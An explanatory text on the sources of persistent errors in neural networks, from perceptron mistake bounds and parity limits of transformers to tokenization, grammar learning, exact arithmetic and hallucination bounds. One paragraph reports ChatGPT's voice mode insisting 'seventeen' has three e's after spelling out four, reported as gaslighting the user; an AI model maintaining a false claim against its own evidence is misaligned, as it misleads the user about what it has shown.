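Making a learner's choices less random does not fix the errors it makes every time. Some of these errors come from the network's design, which may leave it unable to compute the right answer whatever its weights are. Others seem to depend on what the network learned first. The *perceptron*, one of the earliest neural networks, is so simple that mathematicians have proved that training eliminates its errors on some tasks and cannot on others.

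### A limit on the perceptron's mistakes

Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. It sorts inputs into two classes, and each input $x$ is a list of numbers. The perceptron multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training starts with all the weights at zero and changes them only after a mistake:

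$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x,$$

where $y$ is the right answer, +1 or −1. A score of zero counts as a mistake.

Suppose a straight line (or a flat surface, if the inputs have more than two numbers) separates the two classes. Let $\gamma$ be the *margin*, the distance from the line to the nearest input, and let no input be longer than $R$. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, whatever order the inputs come in.

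The proof, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sets it out, compares how far the weights move in a correct direction with how long the list of weights can grow. Let $u$ be a set of weights that gets every input right, scaled to length 1. Each mistake adds at least $\gamma$ to $w \cdot u$, so after $M$ mistakes $w \cdot u$ is at least $M\gamma$. The squared length of $w$ changes by

$$\|w + yx\|^2 - \|w\|^2 = 2y\,(w \cdot x) + \|x\|^2 \le R^2,$$

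because $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is zero or negative whenever the perceptron is wrong. After $M$ mistakes, the length of $w$ is therefore at most $R\sqrt{M}$. Since $w \cdot u$ cannot be greater than the length of $w$,

$$M\gamma \le R\sqrt{M} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

In a small example, two inputs $a$ and $b$ are each either 1 or −1, and the right answer is +1 if both are 1 and −1 otherwise. A third input that is always 1 means the separating line doesn't have to pass through the origin. The weights $(1, 1, -1)$ separate the classes with a margin of $1/\sqrt{3}$, and every input vector has length $\sqrt{3}$, so the perceptron can make at most nine mistakes. If the values of $(a, b)$ come in the order (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), it gets only the first three wrong, and its weights go from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, after which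 it makes no more mistakes.

Training eliminates the errors in this case, and anyone who knows $R$ and $\gamma$ can calculate beforehand the maximum number that will occur. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this maximum does not depend on how many numbers each input contains. The maximum also limits how many passes a trainer must make through a fixed set of examples, because every pass but the last includes at least one mistake.

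The theorem limits how many mistakes a perceptron can make in an endless stream of new inputs, but not when the last one will come. A perceptron could answer a million inputs correctly and then make another mistake. The limit grows quickly as the margin shrinks. With $R = 1$ and a margin of 0.01, it is 10,000 mistakes, and if inputs can lie as close to the line as you like, the theorem gives no limit.

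### Exclusive-or

Now change the task so that the right answer is +1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and −1 if they are the same. This is *exclusive-or*. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two inputs and $c$ for the constant, the perceptron would have to satisfy four conditions:

$$w_1 + w_2 + c < 0, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 + c < 0,$$
$$w_1 - w_2 + c > 0, \qquad -w_1 + w_2 + c > 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $c < 0$, and adding the last two gives $c > 0$. No weights can satisfy both, so the perceptron is always wrong on at least one of the four inputs, however long it trains.

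Training can also leave the perceptron doing worse than some fixed weights, which would get three of the four inputs right. With the inputs in the same order as before, the perceptron gets all four wrong, and the four corrections cancel out. Its weights are back at zero after one pass, so it repeats the same four mistakes on every later pass. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) also gives a limit on the number of mistakes for classes that no line separates, but that limit includes the total amount by which the best line misses, which on exclusive-or keeps growing as the mistakes accumulate.

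One *hidden layer*, a set of units between the input and the output, removes the obstacle. Let one hidden unit compute "at least one input is 1" and another compute "both inputs are 1". The output unit subtracts the second result from the first, then subtracts 1, and answers with the sign:

| $a$ | $b$ | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
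| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The new design makes the right answers possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. Novikoff's theorem covers only the perceptron without hidden units.

### Odd and even strings

Exclusive-or is true when an odd number of its inputs are 1. *Parity* is the same test applied to a string of bits of any length. A program can compute it easily by reading one bit at a time and flipping a stored answer at every 1, but a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, has difficulty with it.

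A transformer processes all positions in a text at once, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, several *attention heads* at every position collect information from other positions. A long text gets no more layers than a short one, so the network cannot take one step per bit.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, cannot compute parity for strings of every length. The proof fixes some of the bits so that the first layer's heads attend to almost none of the others, then does the same for each later layer. The output then depends on a number of unfixed bits that stays bounded however long the string is. In a long enough string, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not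 the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

The same argument applies to checking whether brackets match, but not to checking whether a string consists only of 1s, because a single 0 makes the answer no and an attention head only has to find it.

Language models normally use *soft attention*, in which a head takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn showed that changing one symbol in the input of such a model changes the output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 bits computes the fraction that are 1. To tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, later layers must give opposite answers for 0.500 and 0.501. As strings get longer, the transformer's predictions for odd and even strings become almost identical.

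This limits the transformer's confidence but not its accuracy. If it gives the right answer a probability of 50.1%, always choosing the most likely token will still produce that answer. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a soft-attention transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They also showed that *layer normalisation*, a common step that rescales the numbers in a layer, can make it arbitrarily confident. The design therefore doesn't make errors on parity unavoidable, but the construction shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. On a related task, they found that transformers could fail on strings longer than those in their training data, which is an error caused by missing examples.

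### Five cups and an unproved assumption

Parity requires remembering only one bit, but other tasks require tracking a more complicated state. Suppose someone lines up five different cups and swaps pairs of them thousands of times. A person can find the final order by following one swap at a time, but a transformer must combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this difficulty precise using *threshold circuits*, which are networks of simple gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a transformer can, if the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only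 with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to precision far higher than is used in practice.

Parity lies within TC⁰, which is consistent with Chiang and Cholak's construction. The five-cup problem and working out whether a long formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is true are both among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. If NC¹ contains any problem outside TC⁰, no transformer of this kind can solve either task at every length. Researchers widely believe that it does, but proving it is a long-standing open problem. Hahn pointed out that a proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate such formulas would solve it. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) similarly leaves open whether general fixed-depth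 threshold circuits can pass information about prerequisites through a deep hierarchy of concepts.

The assumption still appears unproved in early December 2026, but AI has recently made progress on related problems that experts had thought far out of reach. An OpenAI model's paper from November contains an argument that a circuit needs at least about $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive $a$, to check whether all the items in a list are different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that this bound has not been fully checked by computer and that independent specialists still have to verify it. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that all earlier bounds for general circuits on problems of this kind grew only in proportion to $n$.

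Even if the new bound holds, it does not separate the two classes. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compare every pair of items at once, so the list problem lies within TC⁰, and the bound is far below the number of gates TC⁰ allows. Still, such progress makes it harder to predict how long the assumption will stay open. The same OpenAI paper proved that multiplying large matrices takes substantially more than $n^2$ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

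Even a proof would show only that a transformer must fail at some length. A given model might still handle every sequence of 20 swaps, and none of these theorems gives the length at which a particular model starts making errors.

### Writing out the steps

The limits on transformers assume that the model must answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate results, it runs the whole network again for each new token, so the number of successive computations grows with the text. To find the parity of a long string, it can write the answer so far after each bit. Each new answer is the exclusive-or of the previous answer and the next bit. Hahn cites a 2019 proof by Pérez and colleagues that a hard-attention transformer can carry out any computation a computer can, if it can write an unlimited number of steps.

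How many steps a model needs also depends on its design. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a minimum number of steps for transformers with standard attention and shows that a network combining attention with DeltaNet can use fewer.

Writing out the steps removes the built-in error but adds chances for random ones. Suppose a model tracking parity has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step. An error flips every later answer until another error flips them back. For a string of 1,000 bits, the final answer is wrong about 9% of the time.

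### Counting letters

Some errors come from how a program prepares the text before the network receives it. As 24 Канал's *Чому штучний інтелект досі погано рахує, але добре пише вірші* explains, one of OpenAI's programs for cutting text into tokens divides "strawberry" into "Str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives a number for each token instead of letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that these tokens contain one, none and two.

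Numbers cause a similar problem. The same program may cut 87439 into "874" and "39", where "874" stands for 87,400. If it cut 8743 into "874" and "3", the same token would stand for 8,740. Writing a number with a comma also changes the tokens.

Errors in counting a word's letters are avoidable, unlike the perceptron's error on exclusive-or. A token always stands for the same letters, so a network can learn to spell it, though ordinary text seldom spells words out. A model can also write a word one letter at a time before counting.

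In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". A journalist then tried it with the GPT-5.5 model, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026). It correctly found three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have fixed particular cases instead of improving letter counting in general, though one failed word cannot establish that. In May, users found that Google's AI search summaries had counted two m's in "Gemini" and one f in "Google". Google called counting within words a known challenge for language models, as Divya (2026) reports in *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*

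In September, ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, even after correctly spelling it out with four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode had been running an older model, not GPT-6. Tokenization cannot fully explain this error, since the voice mode had already produced the separate letters.

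All these cases spread because the answers were wrong, so they show that the error persisted in widely used products during 2026 but not how common it was. They also provide little evidence of how well the strongest models count letters.

### A small model that kept the wrong preference

An error can also persist when neither the network's design nor its tokens force it. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested how its grammar developed. The model used the design of Meta's OPT with 125 million weights, and the training text was meant to be closer to what a child might hear or read than the much larger collections used for commercial models.

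Their test, BLiMP, has 67 classes of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. For example, "Which paper did Jason file before he read the report?" is grammatical, but "Which paper did Jason file the report before he read?" is not. Manna and colleagues compared the model's *perplexity* on the two sentences. Perplexity is higher when a model finds the text less likely, so it should be lower for the grammatical sentence. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

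They saved copies of the model throughout 30,800 training steps and worked out which kind of sentence it preferred in each class, averaged over the first 30% of the copies and again over the last 30%:

| Early preference | Late preference | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

The model had switched to the right preference by the end of training in one of the 24 classes that were wrong on average. The other 23, just over a third of all classes, were still wrong in the last five copies. In total, 10 of the 33 classes that began wrong had recovered, and no class that began right later became wrong.

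Manna and colleagues also estimated when the two kinds of sentence separated, and they conclude that many of the model's preferences, right and wrong, were established by about training steps 5,000 to 7,000. The weights in different layers began to develop differently around steps 4,000 to 6,000.

### How early habits could block later learning

Their explanation is the *Bigram Hypothesis*, named after pairs of adjacent words (*bigrams*). They propose that early in training, the model predicts each word mainly from the one before it. If common word pairs favour the ungrammatical sentence at this stage, the wrong preference becomes entrenched. The evidence against it depends on relationships between words that are further apart, which the model learns later. These relationships provide only a weak correction, so reversing the error takes many more steps.

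One class contrasts the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". The second sentence lacks a person after the final "to", but a model can detect this only by connecting the end of the sentence with "about", several words earlier. In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. The next pair of words slightly favours the grammatical sentence, because "to" is about three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about". Based on these counts, the average perplexity is 1,351.2 for the grammatical sentence and 96.1 for the ungrammatical one.

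Together, the two pairs favour the ungrammatical sentence by about 216 to 1. To assign the grammatical one a higher probability, a model must make the ending more than 216 times as likely after "irritating" as after "about". A model could learn a good deal about the rule and still fail this test.

Other research supports the first step in this account. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* finds that language models learn the statistics of short word sequences early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites similar findings for transformers and an older kind of network.

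Evidence that these early statistics *cause* the lasting errors is weaker. Manna and colleagues examined the 24 classes that stayed wrong and set aside ten, because the two kinds of sentence barely separated or the comparison was unfair. They judged that 12 of the other 14 fitted the hypothesis, as did all 30 usable classes among those that were right throughout. But they made these judgements by hand, already knowing which classes the model had got wrong, and had not yet run their planned test with a bigram model. Because the classes that were right throughout also fit, word pairs may predict the model's preference without having made that preference permanent.

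The scoring method adds some uncertainty. For each class, it compares the total perplexity of all 1,000 grammatical sentences with that of the ungrammatical ones. A few sentences with very unusual words can dominate such a total, so a class might count as wrong even if the model gives the grammatical sentence lower perplexity in most pairs.

### Stuck, or not yet trained enough

More data or longer training might correct these errors. In a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) showed that models learned grammatical agreement from about 10 million words but were still improving on some long-distance relationships after more than a billion. Some of the classes that seem stuck involve such relationships, and 100 million words may have been too few to learn them.

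The training may also have been incomplete. The model had lower average accuracy than all five comparisons in the study, including a simple program that predicts each word from the previous four. The size of the training steps gradually increases during a period called the *warm-up*, which Manna and colleagues list as 32,000 steps. That is longer than the whole run, so if the figure is correct, the step size was still increasing when training stopped. They also trained the model from only one random starting point, so the results do not show which classes would get stuck again in another run.

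In *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023), another model of the same design, also trained on 100 million words, chose the right sentence in 75.3% of BLiMP pairs. It scored only 57.8% on rules like the one in the example about Jason's paper and 51.6% on rules for words such as "ever". With only 10 million words of training text, those scores were 48.6% and 46.7%. Models in both kinds of experiment had trouble with similar rules, but the larger training set reduced the errors.

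Manna and colleagues note that earlier research on ten models from two families also found lasting difficulty with these kinds of sentence, so the problem is not unique to their model. They could separately test whether early habits cause it by changing only the first few thousand steps of training. If so, a model trained on fewer misleading word pairs during those steps should have lasting difficulty with fewer classes of sentence, even if the rest of its training is the same.

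## Rules that must hold on every input

A network may be able to express a rule and still learn a slightly different one that is wrong only on rare inputs. György and colleagues blame this on *statistical learning*, the usual approach in AI, which aims for a low average error. They want researchers to aim instead for exact learning in arithmetic and deduction, where the rules determine the right answer to every well-formed question.

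### Two rules that differ only on ties

Their example compares two numbers written in binary. Under one rule, the answer is yes if the left number is at least as large as the right. Under the other, it is yes only if the left number is larger. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the bits of two 20-bit numbers, both rules use the same sum,

$$S = \sum_{i=0}^{19} 2^i\,(a_i - b_i).$$

One rule answers yes if $S \ge 0$ and the other if $S > 0$. Even a perceptron can represent either rule, so Novikoff's theorem limits how many mistakes it can make. But with these weights the limit is about 120 trillion, more than 100 times the number of possible inputs.

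Each rule answers yes to about half of all random pairs, so the learner gets plenty of examples of both answers. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability $p = 2^{-20}$, or about once in a million pairs. If the training examples include no ties, they are identical under both rules. The learner then reaches the same answer whichever rule is true, and that answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

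The chance that $n$ random examples contain no tie is

$$(1-p)^n \ge 1 - np,$$

which is at least 1/2 if $n$ is no more than $1/(2p)$. The learner's chances of failing on the two rules must therefore add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. This is Theorem 3.2 of György and colleagues, applied to this case. Here $1/(2p)$ is $2^{19}$, so with fewer than about 524,000 random examples, every learner fails on one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time. For 64-bit numbers, the figure is about nine quintillion.

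The bound applies only to random examples. A developer who noticed the ambiguity could add a tie. One tie would be enough for a learner that considered only these two rules, but a neural network might need several because it can also represent rules that treat some ties differently from others.

### Learners that treat both rules alike

A learner could avoid the bound on one rule by always preferring that rule. For example, a program that assumes "at least as large" from the start needs no examples when that rule is true. György and colleagues show that common networks have no such preference, because of their symmetries.

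A multilayer perceptron (a perceptron with hidden layers) starts with random weights and treats all input positions alike. If someone reorders the bits in the same way in every example, training is just as likely to produce the same network with its inputs reordered. With suitable starting weights, if someone swaps yes and no in every example's label, training is just as likely to produce the same network with its answers swapped.

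Swapping the left and right numbers in the examples for "at least as large" and flipping every answer produces examples for "larger". The network must therefore be equally likely to fail on either rule, and with fewer than 524,000 random examples, its chance of failing is at least 1/4 for each.

A transformer does not treat all positions alike, but before training it treats the tokens 0 and 1 the same way. Swapping all the 0s and 1s reverses the order of any two different numbers, so swapping them and flipping the answers also turns one rule into the other. A designer can break such symmetries by building in knowledge of the task, but this makes the learner less general.

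### How training can undo an exact rule

The loss that developers normally use, *cross-entropy*, creates another difficulty. For a yes-or-no question, it is

$$\log(1 + e^{-s}),$$

where $s$ is the network's score in favour of the right answer. The loss falls as $s$ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights even when every answer is already right. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 where this leads if a straight line can separate the two classes. *Gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, moves towards the *maximum-margin* line, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.

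Gradient descent can take a very long time to reach the maximum-margin line, because each example's effect on the update is proportional to $1/(1+e^s)$, which is only about 0.00005 when $s$ is 10. György and colleagues simulated the comparison task with a small dataset whose maximum-margin line is the exact rule, and gradient descent was still slow to reach it.

With other datasets, the maximum-margin line is not the exact rule, and training can move a correct network away from it. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are single bits and that the weights already compute "$a$ is at least as large as $b$" exactly. Someone then continues training on three of the four possible inputs, leaving out the case where both are 0. The scores, apart from a common factor, change as follows:

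| $a$ | $b$ | Right answer | Score before: $2a - 2b + 1$ | Score in the limit: $4a - b - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 2 |

A positive score means yes. All three training examples were correct, and the network already got them right, but training on them introduced an error on the fourth input.

György and colleagues report that Van den Broeck found something similar in a transformer in 2023. He set its weights to solve a type of logic problem exactly, but training it to predict the next token on such problems could then destroy that solution. A loss that only counted mistakes would have left the weights unchanged, as the perceptron's rule does, but gradient descent has great difficulty with such a loss.

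### Examples chosen by a teacher

A teacher who knows the rule can choose far better examples than random selection would give. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on $d$ bits, some set of at most $2d + 2$ examples makes the maximum-margin classifier match the rule on every input. For a linear rule on two 20-bit numbers, which have 40 bits in total, 82 examples are enough, out of about 1.1 trillion possible inputs.

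The proof works because only the examples nearest the line determine its position. The classifier's weights are a sum of differences between "yes" and "no" examples on the margin, with each difference multiplied by a positive number. By Carathéodory's theorem, $d + 1$ of these differences are enough to produce the weights, and each involves two examples.

Such a *teaching set* suits only the learner it was made for. György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron to do very poorly with the same few examples. The teacher must also already know the rule, as people do for arithmetic but not for most tasks they train networks to do.

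The learner can also propose a rule, as in the form of exact learning that Angluin introduced in 1988, and the teacher then either returns an input on which the rule is wrong or confirms that there is none. Suppose the learner starts with a million candidate rules and always proposes the majority vote of those that remain. Each counterexample eliminates at least half of them, so the learner needs at most 19 counterexamples. It also finds out when it has made its last error, which the algorithm in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game never does. The difficulty shifts to the teacher, who must find an error in a large network or establish that there is none.

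### The Neural GPU and long carries

A neural network that had seemed to master arithmetic made errors on some rare inputs. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced, applies the same small set of weights repeatedly across a row of digits, with more repetitions for longer numbers. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) reports that after training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the network multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without error in the tests.

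A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested more structured inputs. Their models also got more than 99% of long random additions right, but they failed when a carry had to pass through many digits, as when adding 1 to 9,999,999. In random binary numbers, the chance that a carry travels $k$ places is $2^{-k}$. A carry of 20 places is about as rare as two random 20-bit numbers being equal, so random tests hardly ever include one. The binary models typically failed on carries longer than that, and most decimal models became unreliable after six digits.

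Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. Models trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30. Price and colleagues then trained a decimal adder 1,121 times from different random starting points and measured how long a carry had to be before the model failed half the time. For 94% of the models, that length was between seven and nine digits. For the best one, it was 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a model that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

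A model could multiply 2 by 2 but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One model got 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded with zeros this way. Different models failed on different pairs, so combining several could remove these errors. However, all of the models failed on long carries.

A model can fail completely on problems containing a symbol that is almost entirely missing from its training data. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic in which a zero appeared only as the last digit of an answer. They reached ceiling accuracy on new problems without zeros, but after 50,000 training steps none had learned to handle problems containing zero.

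### Learning to multiply

Some networks cannot learn multiplication from questions and answers even when the numbers have a fixed length. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got less than 1% of the answers completely right, and so did a larger 12-layer model. The small transformer learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle, which depend on many partial products and carries.

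The same small design reached 100% accuracy when its training data at first included the written steps. Bai and colleagues removed a few more of these steps at each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. Since the design could do the task, the first network's error floor came from how it was trained. It had settled on weights from which no small change would reduce the loss much. A network trained with an extra loss for predicting the running sum also learned to multiply, without seeing any written steps.

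Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, instead changed how the numbers were laid out, putting every product of one bit from each number into a grid. Wei then trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The correct updates move the partial products diagonally into one column and pass carries along it. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors in tests of up to 4,096 bits.

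Transformers and a newer design called Mamba also learned to predict single updates perfectly on this grid, but they failed when they repeated the update many times. Wei's network computes each cell from a small neighbourhood, so a larger grid does not change the calculation. A program also rounds every cell to a whole number after each update, which stops small errors from accumulating.

Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 50 pairs is compatible with an error rate of about 6%, and random tests missed the Neural GPU's failures on long carries. Checking the network on every possible neighbourhood would be a much stronger test. There are fewer than two million, including those at the edge of the grid, because no cell ever holds a number above 3 under the correct updates. If the network handled all of them correctly, it would multiply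 numbers of any length without error.

### Networks with a proof of correctness

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved that training can produce exact binary addition and multiplication. They split each algorithm into small instructions, such as how to add two bits or pass on a carry, and train a network on one example of each. Handling two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, although there are about a million possible pairs. The network then applies the instructions repeatedly, and a program rounds its output to zeros and ones after every step.

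For each output bit, the examples that match the current input contribute to the right answer. Other examples can contribute weakly against it, but the bit stays correct as long as there are fewer than four such contributions, and there is never more than one.

The proof has demanding conditions:

- The network's hidden layer must be infinitely wide.
- The encoding must keep the training examples from overlapping.
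- A program must average the outputs of many separately trained networks, and the number required grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.
- The numbers must have a fixed length, because longer ones require retraining.

Even then, the result is exact only with high probability, because it depends on the random starting weights. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the proofs to networks that work on graphs, again at infinite width.

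*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives proofs that cover numbers of any length. The network controls a pointer on an unlimited grid. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves the pointer. Its training data includes what an expert program reads, writes and does at each step, but not the program's internal state.

The networks were trained on additions of up to three digits and multiplications of up to five. The best ones passed every test at 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, including tests on numbers made of one repeated digit, on which the Neural GPU had made errors. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took 50,070,010 steps, all of them correct. Papazov and colleagues cite a transformer that learned to add numbers of up to 40 digits and got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

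Papazov and colleagues did not treat these tests as proof. They built a faulty controller that matches the expert on every binary addition of the training lengths but stops too early on some longer ones. It needs only 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. They also proved that no general procedure can take two such controllers and calculate an input length up to which testing would be enough.

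Papazov and colleagues grouped each network's internal activity into a finite set of states, which gave an explicit program, and proved that this program follows the expert on every input. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and a checking program confirmed the individual transitions. The proofs rule out errors in the extracted programs. They apply to the networks themselves only under a further assumption, for example that small inaccuracies in the internal activity never grow beyond a certain size. The researchers support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

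Earlier, in 2017, Cai and colleagues proved that a network performed addition exactly, but they trained it with more supervision, using data that also showed which subroutine called which.

### Deduction by language models

Language models learn from far messier material, and they can score well on logic problems without following the rules of logic. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) found that BERT, an early language model, did this by using statistical features of the problems, such as simple counts that partly give away the answer. BERT failed on problems generated in a different way.

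György and colleagues trained a newer kind of transformer on similar problems but had it write out each inference before answering. It scored 100% on 2,048 new problems of the same kind and 99.9% on 2,048 problems generated by another method. Writing out the steps nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy between the two sets, but the model still made about two errors on the second.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for such remaining errors by testing every small case. He defines a model's *zero-error horizon* as the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, correctly multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 without tools, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. Two versions of Qwen2.5 both scored 98.6% on products of numbers up to 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. Each horizon applies only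 to the exact wording tested, and other wordings moved it by about three on average.

In 2025, György and colleagues argued that reliable deduction would require a fundamental shift away from statistical learning, though they acknowledged an alternative view that adding data and tests might eventually lead to exact learning or at least remove the embarrassing mistakes. Since then, AI systems have disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture and obtained a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the past year's advances. So models that learned largely by statistical methods can carry out long, original deductions without a mistake.

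These successes are consistent with the theorems. Solving an open problem requires one correct argument, not a correct answer to every question. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and a proof checker could pick it out. The theorems also concern learners that receive only random questions with their answers, whereas current models write out their reasoning, as György and colleagues recommended.

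Jenne and colleagues also tried to measure what models do on ordinary open problems. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to GPT models in up to three rounds, using stronger models on the conjectures that were still unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs and left 75 conjectures unresolved. Some of the counterexamples were trivial cases that the people who made the conjectures had probably meant to exclude.

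A new instance of the same model reviewed each proposed solution, accepting 84% and rejecting about 20 solutions. No expert checked these verdicts, so the true share of faulty solutions could be higher or lower. But unless most of the rejections were mistaken, models that can settle hard conjectures also produce wrong arguments fairly often.

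## False statements of fact by language models

A network that has learned the rules of arithmetic can work out sums it has never seen, but it can only guess a birthday it has not read, because no rule connects a person to their birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

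These answers were all hallucinations in the usual sense, plausible but false.

### Facts with no pattern

Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and large models rarely get it wrong. A less famous person's birthday may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. If it never appears, the training text contains no evidence of the date, so a guess is right about once in 365 times.

The model could reply "I don't know" instead, but its initial training does little to encourage that. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. It learns to continue a document as similar documents continue, and a sentence that begins "She was born on" usually continues with a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that any model fitted closely to the statistics of human text would have the same problem, even if it didn't predict one word at a time.

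### From checking statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate has a lower limit, even if its training text contains no errors. They show that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. If the training data do not make it possible to tell the two apart, a base model will generate some invalid text.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. The training text follows a distribution $p$, which gives false statements no probability. The model's error rate is the total probability that its own distribution $\hat p$ gives to false statements, $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$.

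In the classification problem, called Is-It-Valid, half of the examples are valid statements drawn from $p$, and the other half are false statements drawn uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can be used as a classifier by accepting each statement to which the model assigns a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements, and rejecting the rest. Let $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ be the proportion of examples this classifier gets wrong.

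Let $A$ be the set of statements the classifier accepts and $B$ the set it rejects. The classifier's first kind of mistake is to accept a false statement. Each false statement has probability $1/(2|E|)$ in the classification problem, but the model generates each one in $A$ with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as high. The probability that the model generates a false statement in $A$ is therefore at least twice the probability that the classifier accepts a false statement.

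The second kind of mistake is to reject a valid statement. Half of the examples come from $p$, so these mistakes make up $p(B)/2$ of the total. Let $\delta$ be the difference between $p(B)$ and $\hat p(B)$. The model then generates statements from $B$ with a probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. Some of these are valid, but there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest are errors:

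$$\hat p(B \cap E) \ge p(B) - \delta - \frac{|V|}{|E|}.$$

Adding the two parts gives the bound:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

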